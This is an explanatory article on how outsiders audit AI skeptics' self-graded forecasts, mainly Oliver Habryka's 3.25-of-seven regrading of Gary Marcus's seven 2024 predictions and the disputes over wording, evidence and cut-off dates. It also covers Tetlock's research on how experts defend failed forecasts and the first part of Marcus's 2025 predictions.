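# Outside audits of AI skeptics' self-graded predictions

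## What a self-graded prediction is and how outsiders check it

A self-graded prediction is a forecast whose author later decides whether it came true. The practice is common in the public argument over artificial intelligence, where some well-known skeptics publish lists of dated predictions and later grade them publicly, usually around New Year. In an outside audit, somebody else grades the same forecasts. The two grades often differ, and can do so even when nobody disputes the facts, because a grader has to decide what the words meant, which facts count and what deadline applies. Forecasters call the final decision a resolution and the rules behind it resolution criteria, which short predictions on social media seldom include.

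### Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks

Gary Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016 and, according to Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, has more recently become prominent by telling anyone who will listen that AI is overhyped. He mainly criticizes large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He argues that making these models bigger will not fix their unreliable reasoning or their tendency to invent facts, known as hallucination. He publishes a Substack newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, which carried a post with five new predictions as recently as 6 November 2026. He also grades his own predictions there, and in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* he reviewed his forecasts for 2024 before making new ones.

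Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist, has worked in the field since 1976. His doubts are mostly about speed. He thinks people confuse the pace of new research ideas with the much slower pace at which machines reach wide use. On 1 January 2018 he posted dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel on his website, and promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is the eighth of these reviews. Each prediction carries a code, which is NET ("no earlier than" a given year), BY ("by" a given year) or NIML ("not in my lifetime", which Brooks defines as not before 2050). As the years pass, he colours each date to mark it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, and leaves the 2018 wording unchanged. In 2026 he judged that the list had held up pretty well and had, if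 anything, been a little too optimistic.

### Grading a prediction of four words

On 10 March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year. One of them was "modest lasting corporate adoption".

A grader first has to decide what the prediction means. "Modest" could be relative to a share of firms, a share of budgets, the speed at which earlier technologies spread, or the hopes of the time. "Lasting" may mean that companies take up AI on a small scale and keep it, or that many companies try AI and few stay with it. "Adoption" could begin with one employee's subscription or only with a system in daily production. The author has the most freedom at this step, because only he can report what he had in mind, and he does so after seeing how the year went. Marcus wrote in his review that adoption was "far more limited than most people expected". He was comparing adoption with other people's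 expectations, which the four-word prediction did not mention and which he did not measure. He also did not say whether the adoption lasted.

Graders can also influence the result by choosing which evidence to use. A survey of senior executives described by the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, put the share of US firms using AI at 78 percent, but the same executives reported little effect so far on productivity or employment. A critic of Marcus could cite the first finding as evidence against modest adoption, while a defender could cite the second as evidence for it, and both would be quoting the survey accurately.

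Other studies support Marcus more strongly. Gizmodo's *The AI Report That's Spooking Wall Street* covered a 2025 MIT report based on 150 interviews with executives, a survey of 350 employees and 300 public deployments of AI. The report found that about 5 percent of integrated pilot projects were extracting millions of dollars in value, while most had no measurable effect on profit. This figure supports a grader who doesn't count pilots as adoption. But it measures financial return, and a company can use a tool every day for years without being able to identify its effect in the accounts. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also points out that the consultancies BCG, Deloitte and McKinsey asked companies about AI in general, including older kinds of machine learning. The rest of Marcus's list concerns language models of the GPT-4 class, so those surveys measure something somewhat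 different from what he predicted.

All these figures come from 2025 or 2026, but the prediction was for 2024, so whether a grader may use them depends on the cut-off date. For "modest", the natural cut-off is the end of 2024. Later surveys prove little, since adoption could have been small that year and large two years later. "Lasting" needs a later cut-off, because nobody could tell at the start of 2025 whether software that a firm had installed in October would still be running in 2026. An author who grades the whole list in January is judging "lasting" before the evidence exists. If he leaves that grade open, he can wait for a survey he likes. Brooks has less discretion, because a prediction of the form "no earlier than 2028" contains its own cut-off.

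The last step is to mark each prediction. A grader can mark it true or false, or give partial credit, a score between 0 and 1, if it is neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. Marcus forecast that people would look back on 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment, and he later judged this overstated but perhaps worth partial credit. The author also decides which predictions count toward the total. In the same review, Marcus conceded that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding. This error did not lower his score on the list of seven, because the list had no prediction about investors.

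### Clarification and its abuses

An author's later explanation of a prediction is a legitimate clarification if it spells out a meaning that readers could have found before anyone knew the outcome. Four words leave little room for detail, but Marcus says that his March 2024 post summarised points he had elaborated in essays during 2023 and 2024, and a fair grader can look for the missing detail there. Critics of self-grades usually allege one of three departures from this standard.

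Charitable resolution means choosing the plausible reading of a prediction that favours its author. An auditor can test for it by grading the prediction under every reading that a sensible person would have accepted at the time. If the grades all agree, the choice of reading made no difference. If they differ and the author reports only the best one, the resolution is charitable. Grading the adoption forecast "true if adoption means production systems, false if it means any use at all" would be a clarification, but an unqualified "correct" is charitable, whatever the merits of the underlying claim.

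Reinterpretation goes further, because the author grades the prediction by a meaning that its original wording did not clearly carry. An auditor can check for this by looking for a text from before the outcome in which the author used the words in that sense. If there is none, the auditor can show the prediction alone to someone who does not know what happened and ask what it might mean. If the author's meaning does not come up, the author probably added it afterwards. Suppose a grader calls the adoption forecast correct because companies earned poor returns. Return on investment and adoption are different quantities, so that grade would rest on a reinterpretation unless Marcus had connected the two in his earlier essays.

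The charge of moved goalposts is that a skeptic says AI cannot do something, a system does it, and the skeptic then names something harder without recording that the system passed. Setting a harder test is ordinary scientific practice and does not by itself prove the charge, so outsiders can check whether the skeptic acknowledged the pass in writing.

Optimists can commit a similar fault with deadlines, and Marcus (2026) accuses Musk of it in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus treats the second forecast as the first with its date quietly moved back. He has a good case, since Musk's later post did not mention the earlier miss. But the new forecast covers only digital tasks and requires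 superhuman performance at all of them, so even this charge depends on a reader's judgment that the two forecasts make the same claim.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

AI skeptics are far from the only people who grade their own predictions generously. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts for probability judgments on a wide range of political and economic questions, such as whether a multi-ethnic state would hold together or an emerging market would grow. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the study covered 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that it ran for almost 20 years because Tetlock had to wait to see how the forecasts turned out. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Those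 with a strong need for closure, meaning a dislike of leaving questions open, were especially likely to exaggerate how well they had done on long-range forecasts in their own specialty and to resist admitting mistakes.

Tetlock uses the term "belief-system defences" for the arguments that such experts fall back on. Two that recur constantly are the close-call counterfactual (the predicted event almost happened) and the off-on-timing defence (it will still happen, only later). Vague wording makes both easier to use, and sometimes unnecessary. Tetlock and colleagues observe that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on context. A forecast that begins "all else equal" is even harder to prove wrong, because all else is never equal outside a laboratory.

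A defence of this kind can still be sound. Tetlock's 2002 chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examined how experts reacted when events confirmed or contradicted their forecasts. It treated whether their defences were rational as a separate question from how often experts used them and how well they protected the experts' confidence. A forecaster who expects a bankruptcy in December and sees it in February had some insight, but how far that rescues the forecast depends on what the forecaster claimed. Brooks's predictions consist largely of dates, so saying "only the timing was off" would concede that they were wrong. Marcus's list includes looser predictions, such as his 2023 suggestion that OpenAI might someday look like WeWork, the office-rental company that collapsed. In his review he wrote that this was unconfirmed but that OpenAI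 was far from out of the woods. This resembles an off-on-timing defence, but "might someday" set no deadline, so strictly the prediction had not failed.

Tetlock's results should be applied to AI skeptics with care. He studied specialists in politics and economics, and had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part. Marcus and Brooks publish forecasts under their own names and grade them in front of a large readership. Tetlock and colleagues expect public accountability to suppress self-justification, but they are referring to tournaments in which someone else scores the forecasts. When forecasters score their own, a public reputation may equally give them a reason to defend a bad forecast.

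### Who checks, and how

Outside auditors have beliefs and friends too. Marcus acts as an outside auditor when he grades Musk's predictions, but he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on the outcome and quotes Brooks in support. His list for 2025 also cites Brooks twice, on humanoid robots and driverless cars. Many of Marcus's own auditors belong to online communities whose members expect rapid progress. To them, a level of corporate adoption that would impress an ordinary manager can look disappointing, and a forecast of "modest" growth can look like a failure to pay attention. An outside audit is therefore another interpretation of the same words rather than a neutral measurement. It is most convincing when the auditor disagrees with the author about AI but gives the same grade.

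Audits of the skeptics have taken four main forms. The simplest is an item-by-item reading, in which one critic marks each prediction and gives a reason. The author can answer each reason, but a single person still decides what each prediction means, what evidence counts, what date to judge it by and what mark it gets. Some critics also use an inversion test, in which they state the opposite of the prediction and ask which version fits events better. This helps expose forecasts that could hardly fail, but it needs care because a prediction can have more than one opposite. The opposite of modest adoption, for example, might be very fast adoption or almost none.

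A reader thread spreads those choices over more people. *2023 in AI predictions*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is one example. Its compiler sets an email reminder for each dated AI prediction they come across, to point out later whether it was accurate. The compiler planned to repeat the exercise every year, and readers could add predictions in the comments. Such a thread can include forecasts that their authors would rather forget, and readers can dispute a verdict right away. Its weakness is that it contains only the predictions one community happened to notice. The compiler also warns that some entries record people mentioning somebody else's forecast, which they may not have agreed with.

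A language-model judge, an AI model that decides whether the evidence supports a claim, is attractive because it can grade claims at scale. In 2026 a writer using the name davegoldblatt used this method to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's Substack posts and grade them. Claude and ChatGPT scored the claims separately against the evidence as of March 2026, and a further step reconciled the two sets of scores. No critic would grade that many claims by hand, and grading them all removes the temptation to pick only the embarrassing ones. However, a person or a model must still split each essay into separate claims and decide what each one means, and two models that learned from much the same text may misread a sentence in the same way.

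In the remaining form of outside check, the two sides agree on the wording, the deadline and the judge before the event, then leave the verdict to a panel or a forecasting platform. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this for scientific disputes generally, with rival camps placing what they call reputational bets on results neither has seen. Marcus has moved toward this approach. At the start of 2025, he announced that Metaculus, a site where people forecast questions with written resolution criteria, was setting up a page for his predictions, beginning with a bet he had just made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. For the adoption forecast, Marcus and his critics would have had to agree in March 2024 on a survey, a threshold and a deadline, before either side knew which choices would help them.

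## Gary Marcus's seven predictions for 2024: seven out of seven, or 3.25

The forecast of modest adoption was the sixth of seven predictions that Marcus posted on 10 March 2024. The others were about how many models would match GPT-4, whether anything much better would appear, and how the companies selling these models would fare. In January 2025 Marcus graded all seven together as "pretty much right on the money". He allowed a "possible asterisk" for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but had not yet released or opened to broad scrutiny. o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers.

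Marcus later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, to critique these grades. Habryka gave each prediction a mark between 0 and 1, for a total of 3.25 out of seven. The exchange took place on LessWrong around mid-2025, when OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.

Habryka applied the inversion test, which compares a prediction with its opposite, to six of the seven items. He skipped the one about hallucinations, which he considered plainly correct. One item mentions a "moat," business slang for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away.

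| Prediction of 10 March 2024 | Marcus's self-grade | Habryka's mark |
|---|---|---|
| 7-10 GPT-4 level models | Right: there are many such models | 0.35: more than 20 models |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5) | Right, with a possible asterisk for o3: incremental changes and no GPT-5 | 0: reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | Right: there is a price war | 1: true enough, though loosely worded |
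| Very little moat for anyone | Right | 0.8: ambiguous, leaning true |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Right | 1: plainly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Right: far more limited than most people expected | 0: among the fastest adoptions in US history |
| Modest profits, split 7-10 ways | Right: most model companies lost money, and chipmakers do not count | 0.1: very high profits, concentrated in a few firms |
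| **Total** | **7** | **3.25** |

Habryka thought a reasonable person could argue for four out of seven, but that five would be "seriously stretching things".

Marcus replied in the thread that this was an "incredibly uncharitable read" driven by motivated reasoning, and that the same treatment would find faults in almost any list of predictions. He said he would respond in more detail to a balanced investigation of his forecasts going back to 1998, when he wrote about distribution shift, the problem of systems failing on data unlike the data they learned from. A commenter called robo was surprised to side with Marcus on nearly every item. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who reviewed the dispute in *AI #123*, mostly agreed with Habryka. He found two predictions clearly false (the number of models and corporate adoption) and two clearly true (price wars and hallucinations). He thought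 the other three depended on how one interpreted the wording, and he judged the list about half right overall.

### Counting the models

Habryka took his count from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation goes into training each AI model. He named 20 models released in 2024 that Epoch estimated had GPT-4's level of training compute. Epoch also listed 22 models that might have passed the same threshold, and Habryka expected many of those to match GPT-4 too, because developers had learned to use compute more efficiently. He acknowledged that compute is an imperfect measure of ability. Marcus had predicted 7-10 models and the count was at least 20, so the prediction failed. Habryka still gave it 0.35, since Marcus had not missed by a huge factor and had noticed something real.

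Marcus conceded in the thread that 7-10 was an underestimate. His January review had left out the range and said only that there were "many such models now". He defended the forecast by saying that only about two such models existed when he made it, and that people were surprised to hear him say they would become widespread.

A blog post from the same week allows a check on that memory. In *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, published on 8 March, two days before Marcus's tweet, Willison (2024) wrote that four models near or above GPT-4's level had come out in the previous four weeks: Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. With GPT-4, that made five models from five companies. Two more in the remaining ten months or so of the year would reach the bottom of Marcus's range. Marcus may have been thinking of an earlier date, since he describes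 the tweet as a summary of essays from 2023 and 2024, and according to Willison, GPT-4 still had no rivals in early February. But Marcus restated the prediction on 10 March, so it should be judged as a forecast from that date, when the low end of his range was fairly safe and the high end was risky.

One commenter suggested, more charitably, that Marcus and Habryka were judging the forecast's boldness against the views of different peers. By mid-2023, the commenter said, people in the circles around LessWrong commonly believed that dozens of GPT-4-level models were coming, based on estimates of GPT-4's compute and projections of Nvidia's chip production. A forecast of 7-10 therefore sounded conservative to Habryka's friends, while the people Marcus talked to found it ambitious. The commenter added that Marcus would have won the point had he written "7+".

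This explains why Marcus felt cheated, but it doesn't change the resolution. Whether a forecast came true is a different question from whether it was harder to make than other people's forecasts, and forecasting sites such as Metaculus score the two separately. Marcus gave an upper bound, and the count exceeded it. As thezvi bluntly argued, a forecast that gives a range is wrong if the result lands either above or below it.

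The last prediction offers some support for a more favourable reading. It has profits split "7-10 ways", and profits go to companies, so Marcus may also have meant 7-10 companies in the first prediction. Habryka's 20 models come from 11 companies, one more than that range allows. A user named lhl, who graded part of the same list on the social network Nostr shortly after the o3 announcement, gave Marcus full marks on the first prediction and listed models from nine companies besides OpenAI, making ten in all. This grade carries some weight because lhl is no admirer of Marcus and opened the post by complaining that his views on AI had been getting worse.

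However, the two lists only partly overlap. Habryka selected models by compute and lhl by performance, so lhl included Alibaba, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Amazon, which are not on Habryka's list. Together the lists include 15 companies. Counting companies brings the forecast closer to the truth, but a thorough count would probably still have exceeded ten.

### A massive advance without GPT-5

Marcus wrote that Habryka's score for the second prediction annoyed him so much that he did not want to discuss the rest. He had explicitly used GPT-5 as the yardstick, and GPT-5 had not appeared, but Habryka gave him no credit.

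The prediction has a main clause, "no massive advance", and a parenthesis, "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5". A reader can take the parenthesis as a definition, so that only an impressive GPT-5 from OpenAI counts as a massive advance, or as an example of the form an advance seemed most likely to take as of March 2024. Both readings lead to the same grade in most of the futures people were then imagining. They lead to different grades if a large advance arrives under another name, which Habryka believed had happened. He called 2024 the year of reasoning models and regarded them as the biggest advance since roughly the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

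Habryka's inversion was "There was a massive advance in frontier model AI in 2024". It omits Marcus's parenthesis, which contained the standard he cared about. The inversion test is supposed to expose vague predictions, but here it settled the argument over wording before any evidence came in. If Habryka had inverted the parenthesis instead, to "OpenAI will release an impressive GPT-5", Marcus would have won easily.

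The best argument for Habryka's choice came from a commenter, who argued that if Marcus had meant only GPT-5, he could have written just "no GPT-5 or disappointing GPT-5". As worded, the forecast could come true even if GPT-5 arrived, as long as it was bad, and could fail without GPT-5 if something else was a massive advance. A second objection was that the grade might depend on branding. If OpenAI had called one of its reasoning models GPT-5, the prediction might have flipped from true to false without any change in the technology. The person who raised this leaned toward grading the main clause, but thought half credit would also be reasonable.

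Marcus's other writing helps establish what he meant. In a tweet on 11 February 2024, which the blog post *Three Hypotheses to Explain $7T* (2024) reproduces, he suggested as a hypothesis that GPT-5 would disappoint, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, knew this and was trying to raise as much money as he could before the release. So Marcus was already considering the second half of the parenthesis a month before the list. A Hacker News commenter, roadside_picnic, found a June 2024 essay that clarifies the first half. In it, Marcus wrote that he was "more confident than ever that GPT-5 won't land this year". He also bet that GPT-5 would still hallucinate and make "wacky errors" whenever it came.

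The June forecast about the release date is a much better prediction than the March one. It has one subject and one deadline, and it was right. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) resolved to 7 August 2025, 17 months after Marcus posted his list. If he had put the June forecast on the list, Habryka would have had no reason to mark it down. Marcus was writing about GPT-5 in these terms before the year ended, so his reading of the March prediction counts as a clarification, not a meaning invented afterwards. But the other reading was also open to readers, and a self-grade that reports only the more favorable one is a charitable resolution.

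Marcus's own review also relied on the GPT-5 name. He wrote that there was nothing that OpenAI itself thought "worthy of the GPT-5 label", which makes the result depend on what the company chooses to call its models. In the same post, though, he described a "GPT-5 level" model as a huge leap across the board, as judged by community consensus, and said that models like o1 were strong in some domains but only incrementally better than GPT-4 in others. Using that standard of ability, he could have answered Habryka by arguing that reasoning models improved too unevenly to count as a massive advance.

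The evidence favours Habryka, with some complications. lhl, who also failed Marcus on this item, compared several benchmark results. On a coding leaderboard run by the programming tool Aider, the original GPT-4 scored 66.2 percent and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 scored 84.2 percent. That was a gain of 18 points, compared with about eight from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. On LiveCodeBench, another coding test, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 67.2, against 32.5 for a GPT-4 version from June 2023. lhl also pointed to models that could handle speech, images and video, and to the increase in how much text a model could take in at once, from about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) when GPT-4 launched to up to two million in Google's offering by the end of 2024. Some of these comparisons start from GPT-4 in spring 2023, so they include progress made that year. The coding results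 are also the weakest reply to Marcus, because he had granted that the new models were good at certain tasks.

Commenters in the LessWrong thread disagreed about whether reasoning models matter as much as a better base model would. One argued that they don't, because a better base model improves every technique built on it, while reasoning models had failed in much the same ways as their predecessors on the tasks the commenter had tried. This commenter suspected that OpenAI had released them because it had no impressive new base model and needed something to impress investors. Another commenter thought that reasoning models might eventually prove to be a minor step, for example if their training only brings out abilities the base model already had, but judged that all the progress of 2024 together was comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This second commenter proposed a mark between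 0 and 0.2, and Habryka replied that 0.2 would be a fine call.

Habryka and a commenter also disagreed about whether o3 counted as a 2024 advance. Habryka counted it because OpenAI had published test results in December 2024 and the prediction did not require an advance to reach consumers. The commenter objected that the o3 OpenAI eventually released was a completely different model from the one it announced, so nobody outside the company could know anything about the December version beyond its benchmark scores. Marcus's asterisk was therefore partly justified, but his grade can't rest on it entirely, because OpenAI also began selling o1-pro, a slower and more expensive reasoning model, that December. Another commenter noted that o1-pro scored far higher on science questions, competition mathematics and competition programming than the GPT-4 Turbo available when Marcus made his forecast.

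Commenters also argued about GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and trained with roughly ten times as much computing as GPT-4. One believed that OpenAI had meant it to be GPT-5 and gave it a lesser name when the training went badly, but still called it a lot better than GPT-4 across the board. Another doubted this account of the name, because earlier whole-number steps in the series had involved about a hundredfold increase in computing, which made 4.5 the natural name for a tenfold one. This commenter did think OpenAI was somewhat disappointed with the model. If OpenAI both intended it as GPT-5 and was disappointed with it, Marcus's guess about a disappointing GPT-5 was not far off. That would support his long-disputed view of what scaling alone could achieve, but it would not show that 2024 passed without a massive advance of another kind.

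### Was everybody expecting GPT-5?

Marcus presented his GPT-5 prediction as bold as well as accurate. "Practically everybody thought GPT-5 was imminent", he wrote, and he "went out on a limb" by saying otherwise. robo similarly claimed that people in late 2023 were talking as though GPT-5 might be a few months away. Habryka didn't believe this, because GPT-4 had come almost three years after GPT-3, and he considered even the end of 2024 an aggressive guess for the next model.

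Unusually for an argument about what people used to think, there were records. A commenter went through old prediction markets and forecasting questions and reported the following:

- Between March 2023 and January 2024, the odds that GPT-5 would come out or be announced during 2023 never rose above 13 percent. In the last three months of that period they fell to between 2 and 7 percent.
- At the start of 2024 the median forecast for GPT-5 was September 2024.
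- In January 2024 the odds of GPT-5 before January 2025 stood at 76 percent.

Another participant had looked up the odds in May 2024 while making plans, and remembered a median date of December 2024. A later snapshot of the market *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* shows a 23 percent chance of a release before January 2025, with the option "before October 2024" still listed at 2 percent. Some of these questions were about an announcement and others about a public release, so the numbers do not form a single series, but it is clear enough that expectations slipped as the year went on.

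The odds from the time don't fully support either Marcus or Habryka. Forecasters at the end of 2023 did not think GPT-5 was imminent, if that means within a few months, and in January 2024 they still expected it to be most of a year away. But they also put the chance of a release during 2024 at 76 percent, which conflicts with Habryka's view that such a forecast was aggressive. Marcus deserves credit for betting correctly against the majority.

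How much credit the prediction deserves depends on the rest of the parenthesis, because "or disappointing GPT-5" gave it a second way to come true. The January odds put the chance of GPT-5 coming out at 76 percent, which left a 24 percent chance of no GPT-5. If someone thought GPT-5 had an even chance of disappointing people if it came out, that would add 38 percent, and a contrarian forecast with a 24 percent chance would become a likely one at 62 percent. The even chance is invented for illustration, but any probability of disappointment above about a third pushes the total past 50 percent. The June sentence had no such alternative, so it was riskier in that respect, though the odds had moved in its favour by then.

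The market's rules also solved the branding problem that came up in the LessWrong thread. In *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?*, a model with a different name would count only if Altman or OpenAI made clear that it was the one everybody had been expecting, so o1 and o3 would not have counted as GPT-5. The rule covers only GPT-5, though, and would not have helped decide what "massive advance" meant.

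### What "lasting" modifies

Habryka called the adoption forecast "extremely false". He defined its opposite as corporate adoption being either very close to zero or among the most rapid of any technology in US history. This was generous to Marcus, because even fast adoption would have counted as modest unless it was among the fastest ever. Habryka marked the prediction wrong only because he believed adoption had been that fast. He wrote that "every single corporation in the world" was trying to put AI into its products, and that he had trouble imagining faster adoption.

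The obvious weakness is the word "trying". Marcus replied that many corporations had tried AI but "proofs of concept are not adoption", and several commenters agreed with him. One of them argued that the gap between attempts and successful use is especially significant because general-purpose AI is supposed to work without a company having to rebuild its operations around it. robo doubted that the projects then under way would last.

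A commenter on the other side cited a survey by the consultancy Bain, which found that the average number of AI uses in production at the companies surveyed had doubled between October 2023 and December 2024. This answers Marcus better than a count of companies experimenting with AI would. The same commenter quoted a comparison of surveys that showed adoption growing by 73 percent a year among firms in Chamber of Commerce data, 78 percent in Census Bureau data and 38 percent among lawyers surveyed by the American Bar Association. But adoption can grow quickly and still be low. A share that grows by 78 percent in a year may have gone from 4 percent of firms to 7 percent, which many people would call modest. On the speed of adoption, thezvi agreed with Habryka and thought the forecast false compared with almost every technological advance in modern history.

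The word "lasting" is also ambiguous. Habryka read the phrase as "modest, lasting adoption", meaning that adoption would be modest and would last. He accepted that Marcus might have meant "modest-lasting" adoption, meaning that plenty of companies would adopt AI but only a modest number would keep it. He thought the case for Marcus was stronger on that reading, though still weak. He also conceded that nobody could have judged that version at the end of 2024, and suggested waiting a year or two to see which of that year's deployments had survived. A commenter proposed an early sign that adoption is probably lasting: a company tries a new robot in one warehouse, spreads it through most of the building over the next two quarters and then starts on a second warehouse, rather than staying at the trial stage. Habryka agreed in principle but knew of no such data.

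These concessions should have changed his mark. If one plausible reading can't be settled yet, a firm 0 is as premature as Marcus's "right". Later surveys such as the Atlanta Fed's help somewhat, since they show no general retreat from AI. But they can't show whether a particular system installed in 2024 is still in use.

Marcus's other argument in the thread was weaker. He cited articles and surveys about companies that did not get the return on investment they expected. A commenter pointed out that the prediction was not about disappointing returns, so grading it by them would mean reinterpreting it.

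### Whose profits?

For the last prediction, Habryka looked at the whole industry. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, was earning more in profit than OpenAI and Anthropic together were spending on operations. He conceded that the leading labs looked unprofitable because they were investing so heavily, and he gave Marcus 0.1 points for that. He added that an investor who had listened to Marcus would have done very badly.

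Marcus accused him of "inventing your own definition" of profits, and commenters mostly moved toward Marcus's view on this point. One who rejected his arguments about the model count and GPT-5 still thought it pretty clear that Marcus had not meant to include suppliers such as Nvidia. The context supports this reading, because the list is about companies that build language models, from the number of models to price wars and moats, and a chipmaker's earnings would be out of place in it. Marcus also excluded Nvidia in the January 2025 review, months before Habryka's critique, so he didn't come up with the exclusion to escape a bad mark. However, he wrote that review after the year was over, and the original tweet contains no such exception.

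Even if Marcus is granted this point, he also predicted that the modest profits would be split 7-10 ways. In his review he wrote that total profits had been "modest at best" and that most of the companies had lost money, which means most of them had no profit to split. Habryka thought that whatever money there was at the model level went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could not see who the other recipients might be. He also inverted the prediction, writing that companies investing in AI would see either very low or very high returns, and that a very small or very large number of firms would take most of the profit. By that test, Marcus's prediction of modest profits fails either way, because returns were very high if Nvidia is counted and very low if it is left out, as Marcus wanted.

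Marcus was right about which companies he meant and that they would not make much money. He was wrong, or at least unproven, about the even split, so half a mark seems fairer than 0.1 or 1.

### Prices, moats and hallucinations

The remaining predictions were less disputed. Everybody who graded the one about hallucinations called it true, though thezvi remarked that neither it nor the one about price wars was among the boldest. Habryka gave the price-war prediction full marks but complained that its wording was too loose to judge properly. lhl gave it half. The original GPT-4 had cost $37.50 per million tokens, based on a 3:1 blend of input and output, while GPT-4o cost $4.40, a fall of almost 90%. DeepSeek's V2.5 cost under 20 cents. But prices for the top models had hardly moved, with Claude 3 Opus at $30 and o1-preview at $26.25. lhl saw this as steady competition, with true price wars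 only in China and among companies that ran openly available models. One LessWrong commenter thought the prediction false because a ChatGPT subscription still cost $20 a month, and was told that the $20 now bought something wildly different.

Habryka gave 0.8 for the lack of moats because no leading company had yet lost its place to a rival. lhl again gave half a point, arguing that many companies had caught up technically but staying competitive took capital, distribution and "gobs" of compute.

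Both outsiders graded the first four items. lhl gave 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 2. Habryka gave 0.35, 0, 1 and 0.8, for a total of 2.15. Their totals are close, but they gave the same mark only on the second item.

### What each reading is worth

Three predictions account for most of the gap between 3.25 and seven. If Marcus's readings of the predictions on GPT-5, adoption and profits are accepted, those marks rise from 0, 0 and 0.1 to 1 each, which adds 2.9 points and brings his score to 6.15. The remaining 0.85 is the 0.65 he lost on the number of models and the 0.2 he lost on moats.

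| Items on which Marcus's reading prevails | Score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| None (Habryka's audit) | 3.25 |
| Profits | 4.15 |
| GPT-5 | 4.25 |
| Adoption | 4.25 |
| GPT-5 and profits | 5.15 |
| Adoption and profits | 5.15 |
| GPT-5 and adoption | 5.25 |
| All three | 6.15 |

Any two of the three take Marcus above five, the score that Habryka considered a serious stretch. The total can also fall, to 2.45 with lhl's half marks for price wars and moats, and to 2.1 if a missed range earns nothing. The total can therefore range from 2.1 to 6.15 out of seven, so readers can learn very little about Marcus as a forecaster from that number alone.

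A middle course would give half credit for GPT-5 and for profits, use Habryka's marks for the other items, and leave adoption unscored until someone can show what lasted. That comes to 4.15 out of six, so the final score would be between 4.15 and 5.15 out of seven, depending on adoption. This would be a respectable result for Marcus, somewhat better than Habryka's estimate but well short of a perfect score.

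Marcus and Habryka disagreed little about the facts. Both accepted that OpenAI had released no GPT-5 in 2024, that more than ten models had reached GPT-4's level, that the leading labs were losing money and that Nvidia was not. Of the 3.75 points between their totals, 2.55 came from wording or grading rules: 1 for GPT-5, 0.9 for profits and 0.65 for the range. The GPT-5 item also involved some factual disagreement about how good reasoning models were, but Marcus's main complaint was that Habryka had ignored his standard. Only adoption, which accounted for one point, depended heavily on facts that neither side had. The remaining 0.2, for moats, was a matter of judgment.

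Better wording would have prevented much of this. One commenter suggested that Marcus could have predicted that no company would publicly release a system in 2024 that was as far ahead of GPT-4 in broad abilities as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3, with the gain coming from larger-scale training. The commenter thought this prediction would have been fairly clearly correct but would have impressed nobody they knew, because those people expected only something like a "GPT-4.65" by the end of the year. Another participant suggested that Marcus and somebody from Habryka's circle write predictions for mid-2026 together and remove the ambiguities in advance.

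## Gary Marcus's predictions for 2025: sixteen of seventeen

The January 2025 post in which Marcus gave himself full marks for 2024 also contained 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence: 17 high, six medium and two low. He worded some of them more carefully than those for 2024. He again expected modest profits from AI models, but stated in advance that chipmakers would continue to do well, and he defined a "GPT-5 level" model by its abilities rather than its name. Several months later, Habryka faulted the 2024 list on both points.

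In December 2025, Marcus wrote that by his count sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions (94 percent) had proved correct. He did not name the failure in that post or score the other eight predictions, though he mentioned three of them in passing.

### Looking for the miss

Most of the high-confidence predictions concerned the limits of the technology. Marcus said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would not arrive in 2025. He expected unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors to persist. He predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would be endlessly hyped but reliable only in very narrow uses. He also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks, the ten challenges in his bet with Miles Brundage, and that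 no company would release a humanoid robot remotely as capable as Rosie, the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*.

The remaining predictions were about business, law and work. Marcus predicted that the United States would still have very little regulation protecting consumers from generative AI, that copyright lawsuits would continue, and that power consumption would rise. He also predicted that AI would replace few if any radiologists and less than 10 percent of the workforce, and that driverless cars would operate in a modest number of cities.

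Marcus's December summary fairly directly confirms six of the seventeen predictions: those on AGI, the Brundage tasks, profits, reliability, hallucinations and agents. So the miss is probably among the other eleven. The forecast on regulation is one candidate. Marcus added that much of the world would increasingly look to Europe for guidance, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of its AI law.

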